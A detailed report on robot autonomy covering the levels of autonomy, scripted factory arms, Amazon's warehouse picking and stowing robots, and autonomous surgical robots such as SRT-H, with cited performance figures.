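# Robot autonomy over the next few decades: between scripted machines and the technological singularity

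## What robot autonomy means and how it is measured

Robot autonomy is a robot's capacity to sense its surroundings and choose actions towards a goal without a person directing it. Engineers have tried to grade that capacity since the 1970s, and some of their grades are now in common use, as when a carmaker advertises a "Level 2" system. These numbered grades are useful but much less exact than they look.

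*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford University course, describes two images that the word "robot" tends to bring to mind. One is the android butler, which can handle any situation but exists only in fiction. The other is the industrial arm, which has worked in factories since the second half of the twentieth century. The arm is precise partly because engineers have arranged its surroundings so that each part arrives at a fixed place and time. On the rare occasions when something goes wrong, a human supervisor steps in.

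Machines that fall between the two have emerged in recent decades, including self-driving cars, drones that follow a person, delivery robots, legged robots and the free-flying robots that NASA uses in space. Their designers cannot anticipate every situation, and no one can stand by to handle each surprise, so the machines have to make some decisions themselves.

### Autonomy, automation and artificial intelligence

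Automation means doing a task with less human labour, often by arranging the surroundings so that the machine has nothing to decide. Gammelli and colleagues treat autonomy as the subset of automation that involves active decision-making. Their example of automation without autonomy is a welding robot. To weld precisely, its controller keeps measuring and correcting the arm's motion, so the program does not fix every motor command in advance. The robot still counts as classical automation because engineers designed it and its workspace together and built in a response to each variation they expected.

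Goodrich and colleagues, at Brigham Young University, describe a cruder form of automation, in which a machine carries out a fixed pattern whether or not it has the desired effect. A toaster on a timer heats every kind of bread for two minutes and burns some of it. A toaster that sensed the browning and stopped at the right shade would, by their account, show a little autonomy. Under the textbook's definition it would probably still count as automation, because the designer foresaw the variation and programmed the response. The difference between automation and autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on how much the designers foresaw.

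Artificial intelligence is the broader aim of building systems that perceive, reason, plan and solve problems in ways that parallel or exceed human abilities. It supplies many of the tools for robot autonomy, but the two are distinct. A chess program, for example, has no body to move. A robot can also find its way down a corridor using search algorithms and feedback control, without any learning. Newer robots rely heavily on learning. Their designers train a policy, the program (today usually a neural network) that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. This is written π(x) = u, where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings and u is the action. The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, in which engineers record a skilled operator's states and actions, then adjust the network until its actions match the operator's.

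### See, think, act

Most robots with some autonomy run a version of the loop that Gammelli and colleagues call "see, think, act". In the "see" stage, software turns signals from cameras, laser scanners, satellite positioning and the motors into information about the robot and its surroundings. In the "think" stage, it combines this information over time to estimate where the robot is, and chooses a behaviour that serves the goal. In the "act" stage, it turns that behaviour into a path the robot can physically follow and then into motor commands, using feedback to correct for disturbances and for errors in the robot's model of its own body. The movement changes what the sensors detect, and the loop repeats.

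In a real machine, the parts of the loop run at different speeds. The textbook's example is a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The software that detects and tracks objects in camera frames runs about 30 times a second. The three-dimensional map takes more computing and updates only about twice a second. A planner computes a new trajectory about ten times a second from the latest map and object tracks. The flight controller, which keeps the drone on that trajectory, often runs 200 times a second, using accelerometers and gyroscopes that may report 1,000 times a second.

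In the half second between map updates, the planner produces about five trajectories and the flight controller makes about a hundred corrections. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 5 metres in that time, and it depends on the faster object detector to spot anything that has moved into its path since the last update. Gammelli and colleagues conclude that a graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges, describes such a system better than a circle does.

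How often a decision must be made also affects whether a person can make it. Nobody could make 200 corrections a second, and nobody would consider them important decisions. The destination is chosen once a flight, and a human may well continue to choose it. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a distance, and the machine handles little more than the fast corrections.

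Some recent designs use a single network for the whole loop. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements, with no separate map or planner for an engineer to inspect. Engineers still often use the older methods alongside a learned policy, as a safety layer or a fallback.

### Three scales

The oldest of the well-known scales is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate submerged vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, each a different way to divide a decision between a human and a computer. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not take.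 At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the human to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. It must report afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and decides for itself whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

Much of the upper half of this scale concerns what the computer tells the human. This suited undersea work, where an operator on a ship might see very little through murky water. In a manipulator system under development at MIT at the time, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt by recording commands to grip, turn half a revolution and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the computer let go, moved back and turned again. If the force stayed low, the nut was off, and the computer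 returned control to the operator. The computer decided only whether to turn again, using a test that a human had written.

For driving, the engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels of automation in its standard J3016. The levels depend on which parts of the driving the system performs and who or what must respond when the system cannot continue.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
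|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the system |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives, under set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
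| 5 | Drives wherever a competent human could | Nothing |

The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the machine takes over watching the road. In a Level 2 car, the person must still do this, even though the car may look as though it is driving itself.

In *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) proposed a scale for robots in general. They split any task into sensing, planning and acting, which is close to the textbook's loop, and record whether the human, the robot or both do each part. The scale again has ten levels, from fully manual work to full autonomy. In assisted teleoperation, for instance, a person drives the robot from a distance, but the robot steers away by itself if it comes too near an obstacle. In batch processing, the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. The two levels of shared control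 differ in who notices trouble. Under human initiative, the person has to monitor the robot and intervene. Under robot initiative, the robot prompts the person for help, so one person can oversee many robots instead of watching one all day.

### What a single number hides

A robot's autonomy can be measured by how little supervision it needs or by how much it decides, and the two measures can give very different results. A robot vacuum cleaner ranks near the top on the first, because it can run for an hour in an empty flat with nobody watching. It ranks near the bottom on the second, because it chooses only which way to turn and when to go back to the charger. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, a paper on groups of artificial agents, distinguishes self-sufficiency, the capability to perform a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the capability to choose one's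 own goals.

Published scales place cleaning robots at different levels. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to artificial agents of all kinds. It places a vacuum cleaner that maps its room at level 2 of 5, because the machine does a well-defined job alone but needs human input to deal with new obstacles. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review of robot learning, grades robots from IR-L0 to IR-L4 and places cleaning robots at IR-L1. The two papers may be referring to different machines, but their scales also measure different things. *A Survey* grades task difficulty, adaptability and social understanding as well as autonomy, so a robot's ability to converse affects its level. Its lowest level, IR-L0, includes both scripted welding robots, which need no operator during a shift, and robots teleoperated in real time, which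 need one constantly.

A level is also meaningful only for a given operating domain, the places, conditions and tasks for which a robot is designed and approved. (The driving standard's term is "operational design domain".) A shuttle that circles one campus at walking pace in dry weather can be Level 4, and so can a taxi that covers a large city at night in the rain. Mirsky's example of level 4 is a warehouse robot inside a fenced facility, and the robot would no longer qualify without the fence.

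Training data also set a boundary for learned policies. Gammelli and colleagues explain that behaviour cloning breaks down when a small error by the network carries the robot into a state slightly unlike those in the demonstrations. The next error is larger, and the robot drifts further into unfamiliar situations. Engineers call this covariate shift. One remedy in the textbook gives the robot an estimate of its own confidence, c(x). Whenever c(x) falls below a threshold c₀, an expert supplies the right action, which is added to the training data before the network trains again. Someone has to choose the threshold, and lowering it makes the same network call for the expert less often and leaves more of its mistakes uncorrected.

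The level of autonomy is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues this for software agents, and defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It describes one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), at five levels named after the user's role. An operator plans the work, and the agent offers searches and summaries. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant can pause the agent and comment but cannot take over. The user is an approver at the fourth level and an observer at the fifth.

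A designer can always make a capable machine wait for permission, but an incapable one can run alone only if its task is simple and well bounded, as Feng and colleagues say. For a robot that can fall on somebody, the bounds have to be tight. Even so, designers can set a physical robot's autonomy separately from its capability. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes kitchen robots with three autonomy settings, which people control with an eye tracker and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot by eye and commands each action. At the middle level, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there alone. At the highest, the user picks a food or drink, and the robot does the navigating and handling.

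Some researchers no longer rank autonomy on a single scale. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, a systematic review of the literature, finds six forms of autonomy and distinguishes what people do while a robot is running from what they did beforehand. A factory arm, for example, needs no one during its shift because people decided beforehand what it would do. Surgery has its own levels of autonomy, but for medical robots *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things together: what the robot can sense, plan and execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

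A Mars rover and a vacuum cleaner can be compared by what people still specify, what the robot decides, and how often a person must help or correct it. Engineers count that help per hour, per kilometre or per task, and call the result the intervention rate. A low rate can come from a capable robot or from an easy domain. The kind of help also matters. In remote assistance, a person answers the robot's question or suggests a course while the robot keeps control of its movements, which takes the person far less work than teleoperation. To judge what comes next, it also helps to know how long a robot took to get from its first demonstration to regular service, and what is holding up the next step.

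### Moravec's paradox and the years to 2073

Tasks that are easy for a child can be the hardest for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but had nothing like a one-year-old's ability to see and move about, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but very little time for abstract reasoning. As a result, he argued, people do not notice how difficult the older skills are. Gammelli and colleagues add that a practical obstacle is the shortage of robot data, which, unlike abundant video, is expensive to collect, specific to one body and limited in scale. They see promise in world models, networks that learn largely from video to predict how a scene will change. But video does not record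 how hard a hand is gripping, so it can replace only part of the experience a robot needs.

Two speculative ideas go beyond all of these scales. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings in software.

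Both are claims about the future, so they need dates. Someone aged 20 in 2026 will turn 67, a common retirement age, in 2073. That 47-year working life is one year shorter than the time since Sheridan and Verplank wrote about undersea arms.

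## Factory arms and warehouse pickers

The most common industrial robots decide almost nothing while they work. A typical one welds car bodies along a path that an engineer stored in its controller, and it may repeat that path for years. A few thousand newer arms in Amazon's warehouses do choose where and how to move, although Amazon has arranged nearly everything in their surroundings.

### How a welding arm gets its script

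An engineer usually programs a welding arm by steering it to each point on its path with a teach pendant, a handheld control box with a switch that stops the arm when released. The engineer moves the torch slowly to the start of a seam and stores the position, which the controller records as the angle of every joint. After repeating this for each further point, the engineer specifies how the arm should travel between points, how fast, and where to switch the welding current on and off.

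The alternative is offline programming, in which the engineer lays out the path on a computer model while the real arm continues an earlier job. A typical arm can return to a taught point to within about a tenth of a millimetre, but it may miss a point given only as coordinates by a millimetre or more, because its links and base are never exactly where the model puts them. So someone usually corrects the offline points with the pendant before production starts.

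In production, the controller replays the path. It works out intermediate positions many times a second and gives each joint a target angle. A sensor on each motor measures the actual angle, and the controller adjusts the current to reduce the difference. This feedback keeps the torch on its path despite friction and the arm's weight, but the sensors measure only the joints. If a part sits 5 millimetres too far left, the arm will weld beside the seam. Some cells have a sensor that tracks the seam, but the controller corrects the path only within limits an engineer has set.

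Factories usually guard against misplaced parts with a fixture, a frame with pins and clamps that holds every part in the same position. Switches on the fixture confirm that the part is there before the arm starts. A fence surrounds the cell because an arm that cannot sense people can kill them. Opening the gate stops the machine. When the welding wire sticks or a part sits badly, a technician clears the fault and restarts the program. How often this happens varies from line to line, and manufacturers seldom publish the figure.

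Unimate, the first industrial robot, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, seven years after its inventor, George Devol, applied for a patent. It handled hot metal castings, and welding came later in the decade.

Scripted arms are very hard to beat at tasks that never change, because every decision takes time and can go wrong, and they have none to make. A car body has several thousand spot welds, so a robot that got 99% of them right would leave dozens of bad ones on every car. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, expects conventional arms to remain central to manufacturing because the work is repetitive and demands millimetre precision at high speed. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) similarly expect that a robot that has learned one task but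 cannot transfer the skill to new objects will lose to a machine built for that task.

### What the rest of the cell costs

The price of the arm is often less than half the total cost of installing it. The rest goes on the welding torch and its power supply, the fixture, the fence and safety controls, the conveyors, and the engineers who design, program and test the whole cell. A factory can move the arm to another job, but much of this equipment and engineering serves only one product, such as a fixture made to hold a left front door.

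If everything except the arm costs $100,000, that adds 50 cents to the cost of each part in a run of 200,000, but $200 in a run of 500. This is why carmakers automate their welding, while small workshops, which make parts in short runs, often still weld by hand.

Autonomy could also pay for itself without making the arm faster or more precise, if it let a factory do without some of the fixtures and programming. Rivière and Denain describe a disagreement about how much this would be worth. One view is that manufacturers have already divided their work between narrow machines and human thinking, and few remaining jobs need a more dexterous robot. The other is that cheaper and more general robots would open automation to firms that cannot justify a custom line. The second view fits the costs of short production runs better, but it depends on robots that can switch between products without weeks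 of engineering, and Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely demonstrate this.

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 354,000 (59%) of them in China. These figures don't measure autonomy, because the federation counts any "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with three or more programmable axes, whether it follows a script or chooses its own movements. Rivière and Denain judge that the large majority of these robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines.

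Production of factory arms is growing more slowly than that of newer kinds of robot. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reported that factories installed 542,000 arms in 2024, 2% below the 2022 record. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated that about 570,000 were produced in 2025 and that production doubles about every eight years. The federation's later count for 2025 was higher, but its forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 implies a slightly longer doubling time of nine to ten years. Factories have room for many more robots, since the federation puts the world average at 152 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, against 1,066 in South Korea.

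### From carrying shelves to reaching into them

Warehouses first automated moving goods and left the harder task of picking them up to people. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker. The worker no longer had to walk the aisles but still had to find the item and pick it up. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, most of them for moving goods, and only a few thousand arms that could handle goods directly, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu that draws on an interview with Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics.

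In the mid-2010s, robots were far worse than people at handling assorted products. In 2015 Amazon held a contest in which university teams' robots had to take such products from a shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour, with a 16% failure rate. A person doing a more complex version of the task picks about 400 an hour with very few errors.

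Amazon's early successes were with parcels, which are easier to hold than loose products. Its Robin arm lifts single packages out of a jumbled pile with suction cups. The cups may fit in many places on a package, so the software uses a model, trained on the results of past picks, to predict how likely each grip is to hold. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) reports that the Robin fleet was sorting several million packages a day by 2023. Huxiu gives the learned method's success rate as 93.73%, against 92.28% for the older method, a difference of about 14,500 fewer failures in every million picks.

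Failures also differ in how serious they are, which a single success rate doesn't show. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that a failed pick matters little if the item stays unharmed in its container, because the arm can try again. A person may have to retrieve a dropped item, and lifting two items together causes errors further down the line.

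### How Vulcan stores an item

Amazon introduced Vulcan in 2025 to work with loose products. One version stows items in tall fabric shelving units called pods, and another picks them out. The mobile robots bring the pods, which are divided into bins about 30 centimetres square, to the station. Vulcan mainly handles the top rows, about 2.4 metres up, where a person needs a stepladder, and the rows just above the floor.

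*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, describes the stowing version in detail. First, a person takes items out of plastic totes, rejects any that are damaged or unsuitable (liquids, for example) and places the rest on a conveyor. One worker feeds three robots and, at the robots' average speed, handles an item about every five seconds. The conveyor carries each item to a wall of 32 slots, where it waits for a suitable space.

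When a pod arrives, four pairs of cameras photograph it. The elastic bands that keep items from falling out of each bin also partly hide them, so the engineers trained neural networks on pictures of bins with and without bands, until the networks could outline each item and estimate its depth as if the bands were absent. The software then estimates how much room the robot could make, for instance by subtracting the widths of the items from the width of the bin. This tends to underestimate the room among soft goods, which give way when pushed. If the robot itself stored the last item in a bin, the software can instead use the force and position readings from that push.

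Next the software chooses an item, a bin and a way to put the item in the bin. With 32 items and up to 52 bins, there can be up to 1,664 pairings, many of them impossible. The deployed version follows a simple rule. It first looks for items that will slide straight into free space, because these attempts succeed most often, and prefers the largest item in the smallest space that will take it. It considers bins where it would have to push things aside only after that search.

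A newer version weighs the risk of each attempt. If p is the predicted chance of success, N the number of items stored so far and T the time taken so far, the expected rate after the attempt is

p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀),

where t₁ is the time a success would take and t₀ the time a failure would take. The software picks the option with the highest expected rate. When the robot is running slowly, perhaps because the pods are nearly full, riskier attempts become worthwhile. In a test on one workcell, this version stored 326 items an hour, against 308 with the simple rule.

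The hardware makes gripping easy. A spinning foam disc first turns the item to a suitable angle on a conveyor. The item then moves between two paddles, which have small conveyor belts and close on it with a fixed force. Meanwhile, a second machine hooks the elastic bands out of the way. If the bin is too full, the robot slides in a thin aluminium plank and pushes the contents to one side while a sensor measures the force. The paddle belts then feed the item into the gap.

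Vulcan checks its work mostly by touch. After pushing, it compares the gap with the width of the item in its grip, and returns the item to the waiting wall if the gap is too small. After feeding an item in, it closes the paddles. If they stop at the item's width, the item is still in the gripper, and the robot takes it back to try again. These checks can fail with soft or very thin items. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and fell, and the force readings didn't clearly show the problem.

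Hudson and colleagues had human observers label 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| Method | Share of attempts | Stored correctly | Kept for another try | Dropped, damaged or badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into free space | 80% | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| After pushing items aside | 20% | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| All attempts | 100% | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The robots averaged 224 items an hour in March 2025, and people on the same floor averaged 243. The robots work more slowly inside the bin than people do, but they make up time by opening the bands while they collect the next item. They can also run for more than 20 hours a day. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots stowed only the top rows, human stowers would work 4.5% faster because they would no longer have to climb.

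A failed attempt that leaves the item in the gripper wastes only time, but a person has to fix a drop or a breakage. Drops and breakages made up about 4% of attempts, which at 224 stored items an hour is roughly ten an hour for each robot. A person may deal with several at once, so the number of visits could be lower. The intervention rate is still high for a machine that works at about human speed, and Hudson and colleagues say that further expansion will depend disproportionately on reducing such defects.

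### How reliable is the picking?

The picking version of Vulcan uses a suction cup and a camera. The camera finds the target in the bin, and software chooses where to hold it. As the cup pulls, the camera checks that only the right item comes out. Amazon says that the two versions together can handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, and that Vulcan can detect items it can't handle and signal for a person to take over.

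Huxiu reports that Vulcan attempted 5,157 extractions between January and March 2025 and succeeded in 4,690, or 90.9%. In about 19.4% of requests, the software found no workable plan and passed the job to a person before the arm moved. If each remaining request led to a single attempt, the robot filled about 73 of every 100 requests.

When Vulcan needs help, a person picks the item by hand, so this is neither teleoperation nor remote assistance. The pod, a whole set of shelves, may then need an extra trip across the warehouse, which adds to the traffic.

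Rivière and Denain give a more optimistic estimate, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Drawing on interviews with roboticists, they put reliability in warehouse deployments of this kind at over 99% and possibly 99.9%, and they describe the cases in which Vulcan needs a person as rare. The robots may have improved in the year between the two sets of figures, and the interviewees may have been counting something else. They may have counted attempts without damage, for instance, which made up 99.8% of the stowing robot's attempts. They may also have counted handing over a difficult item as a success, since the robot has arguably worked as intended. Amazon's counts are the better guide to how much human labour remains, because Amazon separates the kinds of failure and reports the number of attempts.

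Vulcan has developed slowly. Amazon introduced it ten years after the first picking contest. It works at sites in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, and Amazon plans wider use only in 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). However, Amazon expects its number of robot arms of all kinds to more than double in 2026.

### Stretch and the wall of boxes

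Stretch, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, handles a simpler object, the cardboard box, which it unloads from trailers and shipping containers. It is a single arm on a wheeled base, with cameras on a mast and a large suction gripper. Its software finds the faces of the boxes, chooses a box that the arm can remove, and places the gripper against it. The arm then lifts the box onto a conveyor. A loss of suction shows that the grip has failed.

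Boxes vary in size and weight, and they shift during a journey, so nobody can script the robot's movements in advance. But boxes have flat sides, and Stretch does not have to find one product among ten others behind a net, which probably helps explain why it reached regular service sooner. Boston Dynamics first showed the robot in 2021, and customers were using it about two years later.

Rivière and Denain report that Stretch works in the warehouses of the clothing company Gap, apparently faster than a human, and they estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000. Their reliability range of 99% to 99.9% would mean between ten failures and one in a container of 1,000 boxes. Some failures may need only a second try, so a person could have to intervene less often than these numbers suggest.

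Stretch is autonomous only while it is unloading. People decide which container to empty and where the boxes should go, and an employee has to bring the robot to the container. Driving itself between loading doors would be an obvious next step, but the robot would have to leave an enclosed space with one entrance and enter an area with people and forklifts.

### Surroundings built for the robot

A welding cell holds the part still so that the arm can repeat the same motion. Vulcan's station lets the items vary, and a single warehouse may stock more than a million different ones, but it keeps almost everything else fixed. The pods follow a standard design and stop in the same place, under bright, even lighting. Markers on the tools help keep the cameras aligned. No people work in the robot's zone, and the robot's frame lets it move only a short way across the face of the pod. The task is also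 fixed, and inside a bin the robot chooses among a handful of movements that engineers wrote.

Hudson and colleagues credit much of their success to the shape of the machine. A human stower moves the bands and the other items with one hand while inserting the new item with the other. Amazon's engineers used a hook, a plank and a pair of conveyor belts for these jobs, so they did not have to reproduce the skill of two hands. The approach works well at one kind of shelf but would be of little use in a kitchen cupboard.

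A promising robot can fail to last even in a warehouse. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms at one station. Four months later the company added a note to its announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep the underlying technology.

Robots that handle objects autonomously first became profitable where a company could design the surroundings to suit them. Rivière and Denain find that this holds beyond Amazon, and that warehouse robots manage thousands of kinds of object because the place is stable and the task is simple. An owner who controls the building can also accept a robot that copes badly with anything new, since little besides the goods will be new. A construction site changes every day, and its robots mostly do single steps such as bricklaying,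 demolition or surveying.

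## Surgical robots

Robots are common in operating theatres, but very few operate autonomously. The most widely used is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with it in 2025, controlling every movement of its instruments, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). In experiments on animals and animal tissue, a few newer robots have clipped, cut and stitched by themselves.

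### How a da Vinci works

In keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, a surgeon works through incisions about a centimetre wide, using long, thin instruments and a camera called an endoscope. A port in each incision limits a rigid instrument to four kinds of movement: it can tilt in two directions, rotate, and slide in or out. The incision also acts as a pivot, so the tip goes left when the surgeon's hand goes right.

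The da Vinci puts a computer between the surgeon's hands and the instruments. The surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, watches a three-dimensional picture from the endoscope and moves two hand controls. The computer reads the controls' position many times a second and moves the instruments to match, so the tip goes the same way as the hand. It scales the motion down, so that 3 centimetres at the hand may become 1 centimetre at the tip, and it filters out hand tremor. Small joints near the tip work like a wrist, which ordinary keyhole instruments lack. An assistant beside the patient changes the instruments.

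In teleoperated surgery, the surgeon decides where to cut, how hard to pull and when to stop, and the robot makes the surgeon's hand movements smaller and steadier. An intervention rate would mean little here because the surgeon controls the robot throughout.

The surgeon can also operate from much further away. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with a similar system, over a link that delayed the picture and the movements by about 150 milliseconds. More recently, surgeons have teleoperated humanoid robots, which cost less than specialised systems and take up less space. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* reports that one of them removed a gallbladder with a human surgeon assisting. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery, and the procedures took much longer than with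 existing surgical robots. These teleoperated humanoids are no more autonomous than a da Vinci.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgery has its own scale of autonomy, adapted from the one for driving. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 49 surgical robots between 2015 and December 2023, including older robots with newly cleared features, and rated each from level 1 to level 5.

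| Level | Name | Who does what | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything | Not counted |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon has chosen | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 3 |
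| 4 | High autonomy | The robot performs a whole procedure with little human help | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot operates without a surgeon | 0 |

*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still relied on the percentages from this count in January 2026.

The three robots at level 3 prepare bone for artificial knees and hips, take prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. One of the four at level 2 removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a map the surgeon makes from ultrasound images.

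Bone suits robotic surgery because it keeps its shape, so a scan taken before the operation stays accurate during it, as long as the robot has the bone's exact position. The bone-milling robot TSolution One uses the scan to design a cavity for the implant. The surgeon checks the plan, then watches the robot cut. The robot works like a welding arm on a part held in a fixture, except that it follows a new path for each patient. An earlier version, Robodoc, first prepared a patient's hip in 1992, but the FDA did not clear it until 2008.

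Other publications assign the same machines different autonomy levels. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper, puts bone milling at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea after a surgeon has set the parameters and positioned the eye. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. *Surgery 4.0* gives most weight to who removes the tissue, whereas Lee and colleagues focus mainly on who makes the plan. Neither grade shows how much a robot decides once it has started. An eye laser carries out a programmed sequence, so by this report's definitions it is closer to automation than to autonomy.

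### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

Soft tissue is harder because it stretches and slides when an instrument touches it. In *SRT-H*, a team led from Johns Hopkins University trained a da Vinci robot to do part of a gallbladder removal on its own (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the surgeon at the controls with two neural networks, one that plans and one that moves the arms.

Axel Krieger, who leads the laboratory, divided the operation into three parts in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). The surgeon separates the gallbladder from the liver, then closes and cuts the bile duct and artery that connect it to the body, and finally removes the gallbladder. The robot did only the middle part, in which it had to find each of the two tubes, put three plastic clips on it and cut between the clips. ZME Science's headline, *AI-powered surgical robot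 performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, therefore overstates what the robot did.

To produce the training data, a research assistant operated the da Vinci on gallbladders from dead pigs. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the paper, reports about 17 hours of recordings using tissue from 34 pigs, divided into roughly 16,000 short sequences. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives about 18,000 sequences. Each sequence has a plain-language label, such as "place second clip on left tube".

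Some demonstrations began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp or a misaligned gripper, and showed how to recover from it. This helps limit the covariate shift that affects behaviour cloning.

The planning network processes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It outputs the next step, a possible correction (such as "move right arm to the right"), and a flag for whether the correction is needed. The movement network receives the correction if the flag is on and the next step otherwise. It uses that instruction and the camera images to generate about two seconds of motion. A surgeon can also correct the robot by voice.

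The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on each one without a surgeon intervening. The robot still had to pause while people loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for the scissors.

The robot made mistakes and corrected them. When the clip applier lined up with both tubes, the planner redirected it to one. The planner picked the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. A wrong choice probably did little harm because the planner could revise it three seconds later. Recovery matters in a long procedure because small risks add up. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could not recover, it would finish only 84% of operations.

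*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved less, and more smoothly. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that someone could intervene. The team compared it with only one surgeon. They also altered the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same tissue. This comparison is too limited to show which of them operates better.

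The experiment's largest limitation is that the tissue was dead, so it did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye as a stand-in for blood, but dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a damaged artery. Eight successes are also a small sample, since a robot that failed one operation in five would still have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

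### From dead tissue to live animals

Krieger's group had already operated on live animals with an earlier machine, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches two ends of bowel together. Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reported that STAR did this better than human surgeons in pigs, although its supervisors occasionally reached in to help. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* reported that the team announced in January 2022 that STAR had performed keyhole surgery on a live pig under human supervision. STAR needed markers on the tissue and a plan made in advance, which it could adjust as the tissue moved.

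A learned system like SRT-H needs neither, but it does need recordings of surgeons' movements. Kim told Krywko (2025), in *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, that Intuitive releases video from its robots but withholds the motion data. According to Kim, the company said competitors could use the data to work out how its robot is built. He suggested recording surgeons' movements with motion sensors fitted to ordinary hand-held instruments instead.

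Yee and colleagues, in Seoul, built such sensors and published their results in September 2026. Their device clips to the shaft of a keyhole instrument and records its angle, its depth and how far its jaws are open. In the first version, the depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind the other measurements. In a simulator, a policy trained on the uncorrected recordings lifted the appendix in 19% of attempts, compared with 81% for a policy trained on recordings with the lag corrected.

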